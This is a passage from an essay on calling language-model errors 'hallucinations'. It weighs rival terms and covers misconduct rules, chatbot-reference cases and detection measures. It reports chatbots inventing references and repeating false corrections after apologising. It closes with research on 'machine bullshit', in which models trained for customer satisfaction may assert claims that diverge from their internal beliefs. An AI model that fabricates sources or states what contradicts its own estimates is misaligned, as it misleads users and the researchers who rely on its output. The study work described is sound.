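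Pearson distrusts the industry too, and found Klein's argument so satisfying that he suspected his own bias. He objects because he thinks it assumes that companies must have adopted the word for the same reason it is useful to them now. The linguist Ben Zimmer had lent this idea some support by citing Karpathy, whom he described as a founding member of OpenAI, and the Google paper of 2018. If a founder of OpenAI had introduced the word and Google had developed it, it would be easy to suspect a commercial motive.

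The dates rule out the idea that the chatbot industry coined the word to mislead people. Tait and Mjolsness were doctoral students when they used it in the 1980s, and there was no chatbot industry to promote. Even Karpathy's post came seven months before OpenAI was founded in December 2015. How researchers used the word also counts against a plan to mislead. Tait used it to deny that a program was robust, and Agarwal and colleagues used it for translations they called pathological.

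Klein writes of settling on the term, which is a more careful claim than that companies invented it. A company could have chosen an existing word in 2022 for bad reasons, whatever Tait meant by it in 1982. Pearson's history cannot rule this out, but nothing in the record of those years points to it either. Facebook's laboratory adopted a word that researchers were already using, and Meta put it in a warning about its own product. Evidence of a calculated choice would have to come from inside the companies, for example from a discussion in which someone rejected a plainer word because it sounded worse.

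### The claim that companies benefit from it

Pearson thinks companies have benefited from the word "hallucination", though they did not invent it. In his view, it makes a false statement look like a lapse by a system that otherwise reports the world accurately. He takes the point from Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, who would prefer to call the output "bullshit". Förster and Skop argue that technology companies use the metaphor to make their models seem human, and that this deflects responsibility for false output.

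Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, makes a similar argument in the university's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* (2025). He thinks the word subtly shifts blame from developers to a machine that has no feelings or awareness, and makes a predictable failure of a particular design seem like an "almost charmingly human-like quirk". He suggests terms such as "data-driven fabrication" and "factual inconsistency", which direct attention to the data and the design.

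Von Csefalvay compares the excuse to the legal defence of insanity. Under a nineteenth-century English rule, a defendant is not criminally responsible if a "defect of reason" prevented them from knowing what they were doing or that it was wrong. Outside court, people also judge a mistake less harshly when an illness caused it. Calling a false statement a hallucination suggests an illness where there is none. The program has no fault in its code and is doing what its developers trained it to do, which is to produce likely text.

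The analogy is incomplete because the word could excuse a patient without excusing a manufacturer. Calling a car's brake failure a defect, for example, makes the maker's position worse. Marwala and von Csefalvay must also assume that people will stop blaming the company because they blame the model. That may happen, but it does not follow from the meaning of the word.

Two legal cases have addressed companies' responsibility for false statements by their chatbots. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. It rejected the airline's defence that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In the United States, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely said that a real legal complaint accused him of embezzlement. A judge in Georgia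 ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent or had acted with "actual malice". Both decisions concerned the company's duties and conduct, and calling the error a hallucination would not have changed them. The word may still affect a company's reputation, which does not depend on legal tests.

Companies' explanations of these errors are better evidence of whether they use the word as an excuse. In 2021 Facebook AI Research blamed hallucinations on "deficiencies in their algorithms", which places the fault in the design. But it also used the word to promote a product, advertising that the new BlenderBot had reduced hallucinations from 9.1% to 3.0% without stating what these were percentages of. A company that has a name for a fault can count how often it occurs and use a falling count to help sell the next version.

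The same announcement also shows that the personification of AI depends little on this one word. It described the older models as having a "goldfish memory" and believing that Brady still played for the Patriots. If the laboratory had written "errors" instead of "hallucinations", it would still have attributed memory and beliefs to a chatbot.

More recent explanations from the companies are more technical. OpenAI's researchers attribute the errors to training statistics and grading, while Anthropic's attribute them to an internal circuit that misfires. Both groups keep the word "hallucination" but treat the errors as ordinary faults with causes that developers can study and reduce. This is very close to the discussion of real causes that Marwala wants, and that he fears the word prevents.

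OpenAI's account may be convenient in a different way, because it puts much of the blame on tests that the whole field uses and so spreads responsibility among many developers and the researchers who write the tests. But each company decides how much weight to give a leaderboard when it trains a model and chooses which version to release. A reader could accept everything Kalai and colleagues prove and still hold OpenAI responsible for models that guess. Any deflection of blame here comes from the explanation, so renaming the errors would not remove it.

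The same is true of the suggestion that false statements are a by-product of creativity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, drew criticism for a comment that seemed to link the two. Von Csefalvay reads the comment sympathetically. A model that chooses its words partly by chance will sometimes choose unlikely ones, so some of its output will be false.

The creativity explanation has some merit, given the theoretical trade-off between variety and accuracy that Kalai and colleagues cite, but the need for variety does not explain most of the errors that matter to a student. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini on SimpleQA mainly because it abstained more often. A student who asks a factual question, or asks for a real study of school start times, does not need a creative answer. The creativity explanation makes companies look better than the word "hallucination" does, because it presents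 a defect as a necessary side effect of something users like.

On this evidence, companies gain something from the word, but less than critics suggest. Most of the evidence comes from research publications, where technical readers can check what a company writes. Executives and marketing departments may well use the word more loosely.

### The claim that it changes what people believe

Critics often begin by showing that the metaphor is inaccurate. A person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, but a language model has no senses, so it perceives nothing. Von Csefalvay calls the usage a category error and points out that English already has a phrase for what the model is doing, "being wrong".

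Von Csefalvay does find one kind of human hallucination that resembles the machine's case. The brain constantly fills in what it cannot see. When the front of a car sticks out from behind a building, people assume the rest of the car is there. Anton-Babinski syndrome is an extreme form of this tendency, in which people who are blind, usually from brain damage, experience a full visual world. A model that supplies a plausible title for a paper it has no record of is also filling a gap. He still rejects the comparison because the blind patient has an experience and the model, in his view, does not.

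An inaccurate metaphor does not necessarily mislead people. People who talk about a computer virus seldom think the computer is ill, because the word has acquired a second meaning for them. To support the claim about public belief, critics need to show that the original meaning of "hallucination" still affects how people think about AI.

Marwala believes the word serves the industry. He argues that it makes an error sound like an uncontrollable glitch in an emerging consciousness, which draws attention away from real causes such as poor training data. He also thinks it encourages the public to imagine a flawed, human-like mind, which adds to both hype and fear. Pearson, again following Bergstrom and Ogbunu, worries that it blurs the difference between existing programs, which he considers narrow, and the general intelligence of science fiction. Writing in 2024, he thought Clippy, the animated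 paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office, was a better picture of current AI than Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

In a January 2026 opinion article, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Nanna Inie argued more broadly against describing AI in human terms at all. They see "hallucination" as one example of this habit, and later proposed replacing the word with "undesirable output". If they are right, changing this one word would have little effect, because readers would still be told that models "think" and "understand".

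Marwala, Pearson and von Csefalvay argue from the meaning of the word and cite no experiment on how people respond to it. The meaning alone does not settle whether the word would make people trust chatbots more or less. If it makes errors seem like rare lapses, as Pearson holds, we would expect people to trust chatbots too much. But people do not rely on a witness known to hallucinate, so the word might equally make them trust chatbots less. Marwala expects it to produce exaggerated hopes in some people and exaggerated fears in others. All these effects are possible, and they call for different remedies.

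To test directly whether the word changes trust or blame, researchers could give three groups of students the same chatbot and the same false reference. One group would read beforehand that the chatbot may hallucinate, another that it may make errors, and the third that it may invent sources. The researchers would then record how many students in each group looked up the reference. They could also ask whether the students blamed the chatbot, the company or themselves after learning that the paper did not exist. Without such results, the claim that the word changes trust or blame remains a reasonable hypothesis.

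The medical and AI meanings of "hallucinate" can be confused. AuntMinnie asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, whether it hallucinates. The reply began "No, I don't hallucinate" and explained that a machine-learning model has no sensory experiences. This was a sensible answer in the medical sense, but it would have falsely reassured a user who wanted to know whether ChatGPT makes things up. "Do you make things up?" would have been a safer question, though this is a single reply from an old model.

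Plainer language can also mislead. Marwala, who asks for precision, writes that a language model always provides an answer and has no inherent mechanism for saying "I don't know". But GPT-5-mini often abstains, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features. A reader who took Marwala literally would conclude that confident guessing is built into every model, and would not think to ask why some models guess much more than others.

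Doctors have raised a separate objection on behalf of patients. In a letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2023, the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton argued that the usage adds to the stigma on people who experience hallucinations. The internist Teva Brender, whose article had prompted the letter, agreed that the word is stigmatizing in this context and "should be abandoned". The linguist Annette Gerstenberg also calls it misleading and potentially stigmatizing, in a paper summarized in the University of Potsdam's *Zur kritischen Betrachtung des Begriffs Halluzination*. This objection doesn't depend on whether the word misleads the public about computers, but it so far lacks evidence from patients about whether the usage affects them.

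### The case for keeping the word

The main argument for "hallucination" is that people already know the word. Dictionaries define it and researchers use it in paper titles, so anyone looking for work on false statements by language models will search for it. A replacement would have to compete with a term that scientists, journalists and companies all use. Brender, who wants to abandon the word, accepts that finding a better one is the harder problem, because the new word must describe the technology accurately and still make sense to people with no expertise in AI.

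The word is also memorable, which is useful in a warning. Marwala himself calls it catchy and evocative. "Outputs may be unreliable", the other half of Meta's warning about Galactica, could apply to almost any software. A user who reads "prone to hallucinate" learns that the program may produce things with no basis at all. A company that wanted to hide its product's faults could have chosen a milder expression.

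Gerstenberg takes the present usage as a sign that the field and its terminology are still at an early stage. If so, better words may replace "hallucination" as people learn more about the errors. The word's history offers some support, since its meaning has already changed several times. But those changes happened while only specialists used it, and a word in general use is much harder to change.

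Pearson suspects that it is too late to replace "hallucination" in public discussion. As a compromise, he would like people to understand the word as Mjolsness, Baker and Kanade did, so that everything a chatbot writes is a hallucination and some of it happens to be true. This would remind users that a model produces true and false sentences by the same basic process, and that fluency is not a sign of accuracy.

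Pearson's usage has two drawbacks. First, if all output is hallucination, the word no longer distinguishes false output from the rest, and a student who asks how often a chatbot hallucinates learns nothing from the answer "always". Second, it would hide a difference between guesses and well-founded answers. The same mechanism produces both, but the internal signals that Lindsey and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues found suggest that what happens inside the model differs between the two.

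How well the current usage warns people depends on what they think the word means. The radiologist Rajesh Bhayana told AuntMinnie in 2023 that academics and the public now commonly understand it to describe the "nonsensical text" that language models sometimes produce. *Merriam-Webster*'s definition uses "plausible" instead of "nonsensical", and the difference is important for students because nonsense is easy to spot. A student who expects a hallucination to look like nonsense has no reason to check an invented paper on school start times with a sensible title, three authors and a journal, and even less reason to check a real paper whose results the chatbot has reversed.

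## Fabrication and falsification as replacement terms

Robin Emsley, the editor of the journal *Schizophrenia*, encountered both errors, the invented paper and the misreported one, when he tried ChatGPT in 2023. In *ChatGPT*, an editorial about the experience, Emsley (2023) called "hallucination" a charitable name for these errors and preferred "fabrication" and "falsification", terms from the rules on research misconduct.

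### Emsley's test of ChatGPT

Emsley was planning a study of changes in brain structure associated with antipsychotic drugs, using MRI scans from an existing dataset. He described the data to ChatGPT and asked for help with the design. Most of ChatGPT's suggestions were sensible but predictable, and it recommended consulting a statistician about the statistical details.

The trouble began when he asked ChatGPT which brain regions would be of particular interest. It suggested the thalamus, which he had not expected, so he asked for supporting literature. ChatGPT gave him five references, including papers by established researchers in reputable journals. He grew more enthusiastic because the studies were new to him and opened up further possibilities for the analysis.

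He then looked for the papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. The first was a well-known study, but it did not focus on the thalamus. He searched for the other four by author, title and journal, but could not find three of them there or on Google Scholar. The DOIs, the codes that identify individual publications, led to unrelated papers.

Next he asked about studies he knew well, including his own, and some of the answers were plainly wrong. When he told ChatGPT to check one of the incorrect references, the reply contained an apology and a "correct" reference that was also wrong. A third attempt failed too. Finally he had ChatGPT write an editorial about its own use in research, with up to six references. One of the six did not exist and another was inappropriate.

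This was one person's informal test, but Emsley published the five references and the generated editorial so that readers could check them, and he cites several studies that found similar errors. His questions about his own papers are the most revealing part, because anyone can search for a title, but only someone who knows a paper, or reads it, will notice that a summary gets its findings wrong. Emsley thought false references had received the most attention because they are the easiest errors to detect.

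He objects to "hallucination" because hallucinations are false perceptions, and what he had encountered were fabrications and falsifications. He used the US Office of Research Integrity's definitions of those two terms.

### What the misconduct rules require

The Office of Research Integrity, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees misconduct cases in research that the US Public Health Service funds. HHS revised its rule in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), and all the new requirements have applied since 1 January 2026. The rule covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. HHS defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification is misrepresenting research in its records by interfering with the equipment, materials or methods, or by "changing or omitting data or results".

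Neither definition mentions a motive, but state of mind is one of the conditions for a finding of misconduct. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the conduct must depart significantly from accepted practice, and the person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The evidence must also make the allegation more likely true than not.

Recklessness matters most for AI output, since few researchers set out to cite papers that don't exist. HHS defines it as "indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The National Law Review notes that the 2005 version of the rule left the word undefined. HHS at first proposed "without proper caution despite a known risk", and the final wording looks harder to satisfy. A researcher who checks only some of the references in a chatbot's draft has not shown proper caution, but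 is not obviously indifferent to the risk.

Honest error is not misconduct. The Office of Research Integrity's nonbinding *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) suggests that institutions recognize it by considering whether the problem occurred once or as part of a pattern, whether most of the errors moved the data towards the researcher's hypothesis, and whether the researcher took reasonable steps to correct the data.

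### Which model errors fit the definitions

The student who asks a chatbot about school start times could encounter any of the errors below except the one about Edison, which is an example of common misconceptions in general.

| Model output | Closest term | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A study that does not exist | Fabrication | Well in ordinary English, less well under the federal rule |
| Exam results from a trial that nobody ran | Fabrication | Well, because the output makes up results |
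| "Marks went up", when the paper found no change | Falsification | Well in wording, because the output changes a result |
| A summary that leaves out the finding on marks | Falsification | Well, because the definition includes omission |
| A real paper cited for a claim it does not address | Falsification | Loosely, because nothing in the paper has changed |
| A reference that combines parts of several real papers | Either | The parts are real but the paper is not |
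| A wrong average of four schools' marks | Neither | It is a mistake in arithmetic |
| "Edison invented the light bulb" | Neither | The output repeats a common belief |
| A paper that its journal has since retracted | Neither | The paper exists and the output may describe it accurately |

Emsley's main example, the invented reference, fits the federal definition of fabrication poorly, because the definition concerns "data or results" and a reference is usually neither. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, use the US Office of Management and Budget's definition of data as the recorded facts that scientists accept as necessary to validate a finding. Most references only give credit or background. The rule also applies to what someone records or reports, so a false sentence in a chat window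 is not yet fabrication in the legal sense, but it could become so if a researcher copies it into a paper.

"Falsification" has a similar problem. HHS's wording suits a scientist who alters the results of an experiment, whereas Emsley applied the word to false accounts of other people's papers. Resnik and Hosseini class such accounts separately as a "contextually inaccurate citation", where a real work does not support what the author cites it for. Their example cites Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* for a claim about ethical standards that Kuhn never made. They consider this poor scholarship but not misconduct. Such citations were also common long before chatbots. Resnik and Hosseini cite a meta-analysis that found inaccuracies in almost 17% of quotations in medical publications.

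In ordinary use, though, the two words have an advantage over "hallucination" because they separate errors that people must check in different ways. A student can expose a fabricated paper by searching for it, but has to open the cited paper to expose a falsified finding. "Falsification" also covers a summary that leaves out the main result, which Xia and colleagues' narrow sense of "hallucination" would exclude.

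The distinction works best for documents, because a document either exists or doesn't. It is harder to apply to the three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. He has a real birthday, which the output misreports, and that suggests falsification. But the model apparently had no record of the date to alter, so "fabrication" fits better. Both terms depend on how an output compares with the world, and give little information about how the model produced it.

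Anyone who replaced "hallucination" with "fabrication" and "falsification" everywhere would still need a third word, perhaps "error", for arithmetic mistakes, misconceptions and outdated answers. This drawback is smaller than it seems, because Bang and colleagues' definition of "hallucination" also excludes misconceptions and outdated answers.

### Whether the words accuse the model

People who fabricate results normally know that no experiment produced them. Calling a language model's false statements "fabrication" may therefore suggest that the model is lying, which is a harsher human comparison than hallucinating. Critics who dislike "hallucination" because it suggests a mind have as much reason to dislike "fabrication".

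Emsley's editorial shows how easily this happens. He compares ChatGPT to a colleague with pseudologia fantastica, or pathological lying. When ChatGPT repeatedly failed to put citations into the editorial he had requested, he saw "a decided reluctance to perform the task" and wondered whether their earlier exchange about false references was the cause. He adds that if we assume there was no malicious intent, "confabulation", the medical term for false memories produced without any wish to deceive, would be a better description.

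Since he gives no evidence of malice in the program, his reasoning seems to favour "confabulation" over the words in his title. But he did not need to back away from those words, because the federal definitions do not include malice. Even a finding of misconduct does not require it, since recklessness is enough.

A better reply to the objection is that "fabricated" can describe a product without describing anyone's motive. Researchers already use it this way. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* counts a citation as fabricated if a search of PubMed and the open web cannot find it. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led an audit of biomedical papers for *The Lancet*, also calls nonexistent references "fabricated", but he told Retraction Watch, for *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), that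 many are probably honest mistakes by authors who did not verify what an AI tool gave them.

The Danish Board on Research Misconduct made the same distinction in a February 2025 decision. Its annual report, *Årsberetning 2025*, describes a grant application for which an outside consultancy was responsible. The application contained eight fictitious references produced by generative AI and did not disclose the use of AI. The board ruled that this was fabrication but not misconduct. According to the University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?*, the board found neither intent nor gross negligence because the researchers had not written the sections in question and had followed their institution's guidelines for reviewing the application.

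This reply works better for "fabricated reference" than for "the model fabricated a reference", which still sounds like an accusation. It also works better for fabrication than for falsification. The phrase "falsified summary" suggests that someone tampered with the summary, and philosophers of science use "falsify" to mean showing that a theory is false. "Misreported" would convey Emsley's meaning with less risk of confusion.

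### Who is responsible for unchecked output

A language model cannot commit misconduct under the American rule, because HHS defines the respondent (the accused party) as an individual. Only a person can be held responsible, such as the researcher who puts the false output into a paper or grant application.

Resnik and Hosseini used to think that hallucinated citations were not misconduct. They now argue that such citations can be, and give the example of an imaginary review of a drug's side effects. The review reports that five of 100 articles mention a particular reaction, but a chatbot invented all five. A review's findings depend on the articles it covers, so these references are data and the researcher has fabricated them. Models are well known for inventing references, so a researcher who never checked was indifferent to a known risk and therefore reckless. In an earlier article, *The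 ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*, Resnik and Hosseini had already warned that using ChatGPT to write a paper without careful checking could count as reckless misconduct. The newer article also explains when a citation counts as data.

They cite no ruling in which a US agency has adopted this argument. They acknowledge that institutions have rarely found misconduct based on recklessness alone, and that the officials who wrote the federal definition more than twenty years ago were probably not thinking of AI. The step from "well known" to "known" may also be difficult. A researcher could honestly believe that a chatbot with web search no longer invents papers, and an institution would have to decide whether that belief excuses not checking.

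The Danish board has gone further than Resnik and Hosseini would. In May 2025 it found that Hans Bonde, a former professor at the University of Copenhagen, had committed misconduct by submitting a manuscript with ten fictitious passages and references from generative AI. One invented work was attributed to John Doe. The journal's editor noticed the errors, and Bonde withdrew the manuscript before publication. The board gave weight to the number of errors and his long experience as a researcher.

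All ten were in the introduction. Bonde admits he made a mistake but denies that it was serious enough to be misconduct, and in 2026 his lawyer asked the board to reopen the case. A legal opinion supporting the request, described in the University Post's *Embattled Hans Bonde seeks to reopen landmark AI ruling*, argues that "data" means the material under study, not background literature. Thomas Riis, a law professor at the same university, disagrees. He told the University Post that the preparatory documents for the Danish law call for a broad reading of "data". Background references like these would probably not count under Resnik and Hosseini's test.

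Swedish law, which Halmstad University (2025) quotes, also requires intent or gross negligence. The Swedish national board found misconduct in a Lund University doctoral thesis with 14 fabricated references (Lundagård, *AI use suspected in Lund University doctoral thesis*). The researcher denied using AI and blamed stress and reference software. The finding did not depend on proof that a chatbot was involved. This is sensible, because a reader who looks for the paper faces the same problem whatever produced the reference.

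HHS counts students as members of an institution and theses as research records, but its rule applies to research with Public Health Service support. A student's ordinary essay on school start times instead falls under the rules of the school or university, which may be stricter or more lenient.

### How journals and archives have responded

Publishers disagree about what to do when a paper contains a false reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argued in a commentary on Topaz's audit that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Resnik told Retraction Watch that the response should depend on the reference's role in the paper. Topaz agrees with Resnik. He would retract a paper in which 18 of 30 references appear to be fabricated, but thinks a correction may be enough for one or two incidental cases, as in 91%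 of the papers his team identified.

PLOS, which publishes several scientific journals, does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct. Its head of publication ethics told Retraction Watch that misconduct involves intent and that institutions, not journals, must decide whether it occurred. Taylor & Francis returns papers with doubtful references to their authors and usually rejects a paper if these make up more than a small proportion. In education research, the British Educational Research Association removed 19 papers from its journals in May 2026 over suspected AI-generated references, according to Grove (2026), in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*

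In the same month, arXiv, an online archive where scientists post papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Its code of conduct, quoted by FlowingData (2026), makes each author responsible for a paper's contents "irrespective of how the contents were generated". A ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as a nonexistent reference or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers, the CERN Courier (2026) reports. A section chair must confirm each ban, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web.

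Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, told Grove that citing a hallucinated reference is like driving slightly over the speed limit. He considers it much worse to cite a real paper for something it does not say. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, replied that authors who do not check their references cannot expect readers to trust their data, and he would retract such papers even when the error was unintentional.

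Some people who take hallucinated references more seriously than Miller does support his point about real papers. Hosseini told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are a "bigger and more important problem", and that the research community is far from being able to detect them. Emsley noticed the same imbalance in 2023. The new penalties mostly target fabrication because an editor can prove that a paper does not exist. They do little about falsification, which takes more work to find and is easier for authors to defend as a difference of interpretation.

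These bodies all allow researchers to use AI and hold the author responsible for the result. Emsley's experience is good evidence that people need to check a chatbot's references, but he advised against using ChatGPT as an aid to scientific writing at all. He asked how anyone could permit such a defective tool without "calls for prohibition of its further use in the research environment".

He was also judging a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and he did not say which one. A current chatbot with web search would be much less likely to refer him to three papers he could not find, but it might still misreport his own studies.

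## Confabulation, bullshit and other proposed names

Critics have proposed several other names for false statements by language models. Emsley thought "confabulation" was a better word than "hallucination", if nobody assumed malice. "Bullshit" comes from philosophy, "mirage" from optics and "undesirable output" from plain English. Each name highlights a different feature of the statements, and most suggest a different remedy.

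### Confabulation in medicine

A person who confabulates produces a false memory, usually to fill a gap, without realizing that it is false. Doctors see this in dementia, after some brain injuries and in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, recommend the word for language models because a model has no senses with which to hallucinate. The invented paper on school start times fits the word well, because its title, authors and journal all suit the subject and fill a gap where a real reference should be. Smith and colleagues concede that "confabulation" is less familiar and less evocative than "hallucination".

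They also think that "confabulation" does not imply consciousness or subjective experience. That is doubtful, because patients who confabulate normally believe what they are saying, and a belief is as much a state of mind as a perception is. Bergstrom and Ogbunu consider the word an improvement on "hallucination", but they object in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023) that both medical words refer to a malfunction, whereas a model that guesses is working as designed.

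Smith and colleagues use the word to argue for human oversight as the remedy. They say that when the right side of the brain is damaged, the left side produces confident, literal and over-optimistic accounts of the world. They compare a language model to the left side working alone, and a human checker to the missing right side. This comparison adds little to the case for human checking, which depends on how often models make errors and whether people can catch them.

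The word "confabulation" also does little to answer the complaint about stigma. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) report in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that Østergaard and Nielbo called "hallucination" a "highly stigmatizing metaphor". But Smith and colleagues list schizophrenia and dementia among the conditions in which people confabulate, so "confabulation" would associate many of the same patients, and some others, with unreliable software. A defender of the term could reply that few people outside medicine know it well enough to make the connection.

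De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* that "confabulation" suits chatbots, while "hallucination" suits programs that turn speech into text. OpenAI's speech program Whisper sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke, especially when a recording is silent or unclear. Adding something that is not in the signal resembles a false perception in function, though not in experience. By the same reasoning, "hallucination" would suit a claim that a model adds when summarizing an uploaded paper, and "confabulation" would suit a false answer produced from memory. This is close to the existing distinction between faithfulness and factuality errors. De Boer and colleagues use neither word when a model repeats an error from its training data, because the model is then "simply misinformed".

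### One question under two technical definitions

Computer scientists have given "confabulation" narrower meanings, two of which conflict. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that controls a model's random choices. Kim and colleagues use it for a confident wrong answer that stays wrong however they reword the question or adjust the settings. Yarin Gal of Oxford co-wrote both papers.

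Farquhar and colleagues give the example "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug, and the correct answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. If a model sometimes gives that answer and sometimes gives G12D, a different mutation, they say it confabulates. Kim and colleagues would reason that the model can evidently reach the right answer. They would call the error a "semantic illusion" if the model's first reply was G12D, and would record no hallucination if it was G12C. Neither "confabulation" nor "semantic illusion" would apply to a model that always answers G12D.

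| Replies to the Sotorasib question | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| G12D at first, G12C on some later attempts | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| G12D on every attempt | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Various wrong answers, never the right one | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Various wrong answers and one "I don't know" | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |

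The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues use this question to explain what a confabulation is not, while De Boer and colleagues use it as an example of when ChatGPT is likely to confabulate.

Each technical definition matches a remedy. Arbitrary errors show up when someone asks the same question several times, and Farquhar and colleagues built a detector on this principle. It collects about ten answers from the model and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. It then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups, a quantity called semantic entropy. In the simplest version, where p is the share of answers in each group:

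semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Ten answers with the same meaning give 0. Six answers of G12C and four of G12D give 0.67, and ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.30. A high value is a sign that the model may be guessing. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, the method separated wrong answers from right ones with an average score of 0.79, where chance is 0.5. A similar measure that ignored meaning scored 0.69. The models are now old, and the grouping sometimes failed, in one case treating "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers.

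A student could try a rough version by asking for the same reference in several new chats. If the authors change each time, the paper probably does not exist. Even if they stay the same, the student still has to look for the paper, because the method cannot detect an error the model makes consistently.

Kim and colleagues are most concerned with those consistent errors. They tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two fairly small models. Methods based on uncertainty estimates corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but no more than 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. Among the signs of uncertainty, those inside the model were the most useful for detecting confabulations, because the wording of a confident answer contains no clue.

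Even on this definition, the number of confabulations depends on whether the prompt invites the model to abstain. Among questions that the models first answered wrongly, 36% counted as confabulations. When the researchers told the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, that share fell to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%.

Both definitions are more precise than the usual ones for "hallucination", but the replacement word now has the same problem as the original because its meaning depends on the author.

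### Bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" a technical meaning in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A liar pays attention to the truth in order to lead others away from it, while a bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt adds that bullshitters deceive others about what they are up to, and that bullshit "need not be false". A student who writes a confident essay about an unread book is bullshitting, even if some of the guesses are right.

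Bergstrom and Ogbunu applied the idea to chatbots in 2023. In their example, ChatGPT claims that Mars has a population of 2.5 billion. They blame ChatGPT's design, which leads it to guess when its training data don't cover a question. They anticipate the objection that bullshitting requires an intention, which a program may not have. They answer that the intention can belong to the system's makers, if they design it to impress people without taking enough care that its output is true.

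The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater developed the argument in a 2024 paper, also called *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is intended to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They consider it clear that ChatGPT produces the soft kind, because either it has no intentions, and so doesn't intend to tell the truth, or its design suggests that its intentions concern sounding human. In their Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they write that ChatGPT "never tries to represent the world". They are more cautious about saying that it produces hard bullshit, because that depends on disputed views about what an intention is.

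Pantsar and Fabry reply that even the soft version treats a program too much like a person. Hicks and colleagues define soft bullshit as bullshit produced without any wish to mislead people about the speaker's agenda, but ChatGPT has no agenda to mislead anyone about. Against the hard version, they argue that people can describe a program as if it had intentions even when it has none. They also find no evidence that OpenAI's developers set out to deceive users about what ChatGPT is for. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* makes the related objection that Frankfurt's concept does not apply to a system that is not an agent.

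Hicks and colleagues accept that bullshit can be true, and they apply the word to everything ChatGPT produces. Used this way, "bullshit" cannot serve as a name for errors, and neither can "hallucination" in Pearson's broad sense.

The word "bullshit" implies that we should distrust all of a chatbot's output and hold people responsible for it. Those people may include users, since Hicks and colleagues suggest that a student who hands in a chatbot's essay without caring whether it is accurate is also bullshitting. Another coinage, "botshit", refers to people's uncritical use of chatbot text that contains false statements. Among technical remedies, search has helped a great deal in practice, although Hicks and colleagues doubted that connecting a model to a search engine or database would help much. They expected the model to use the material only to sound more convincing.

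### Whether models are indifferent to truth

"Indifferent to truth" can mean two things. Hicks and colleagues argue mainly that a model cannot care about truth because it cannot care about anything. They may be right, but a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature even though the thermometer does not care about it. The phrase can also mean that a model's statements do not depend on the information it has. Researchers can test this second claim, and it is wrong as a general description of language models. For instance, the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku affect whether the model answers a question or declines.

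Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference in the second sense. They first ask a model a multiple-choice question and use the probability of its first token as its "internal belief" that a statement is true. They then record whether the model asserts or denies the statement in an ordinary reply. The Bullshit Index is:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

In this formula, r is the correlation between the model's probabilities and its claims. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% to four statements. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01, so its claims follow its internal estimates closely. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, r is 0 and the index is 1. If it denies the two likely statements and asserts the two unlikely ones, r is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01. Liang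 and colleagues would call this last pattern lying, because the claims still depend on the estimates but contradict them.

Their main experiment simulated a shop where an assistant helped a customer who wanted a particular feature, such as 5G in a phone. The researchers controlled whether the assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it didn't, or no information either way. They compared small Llama models before and after further training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

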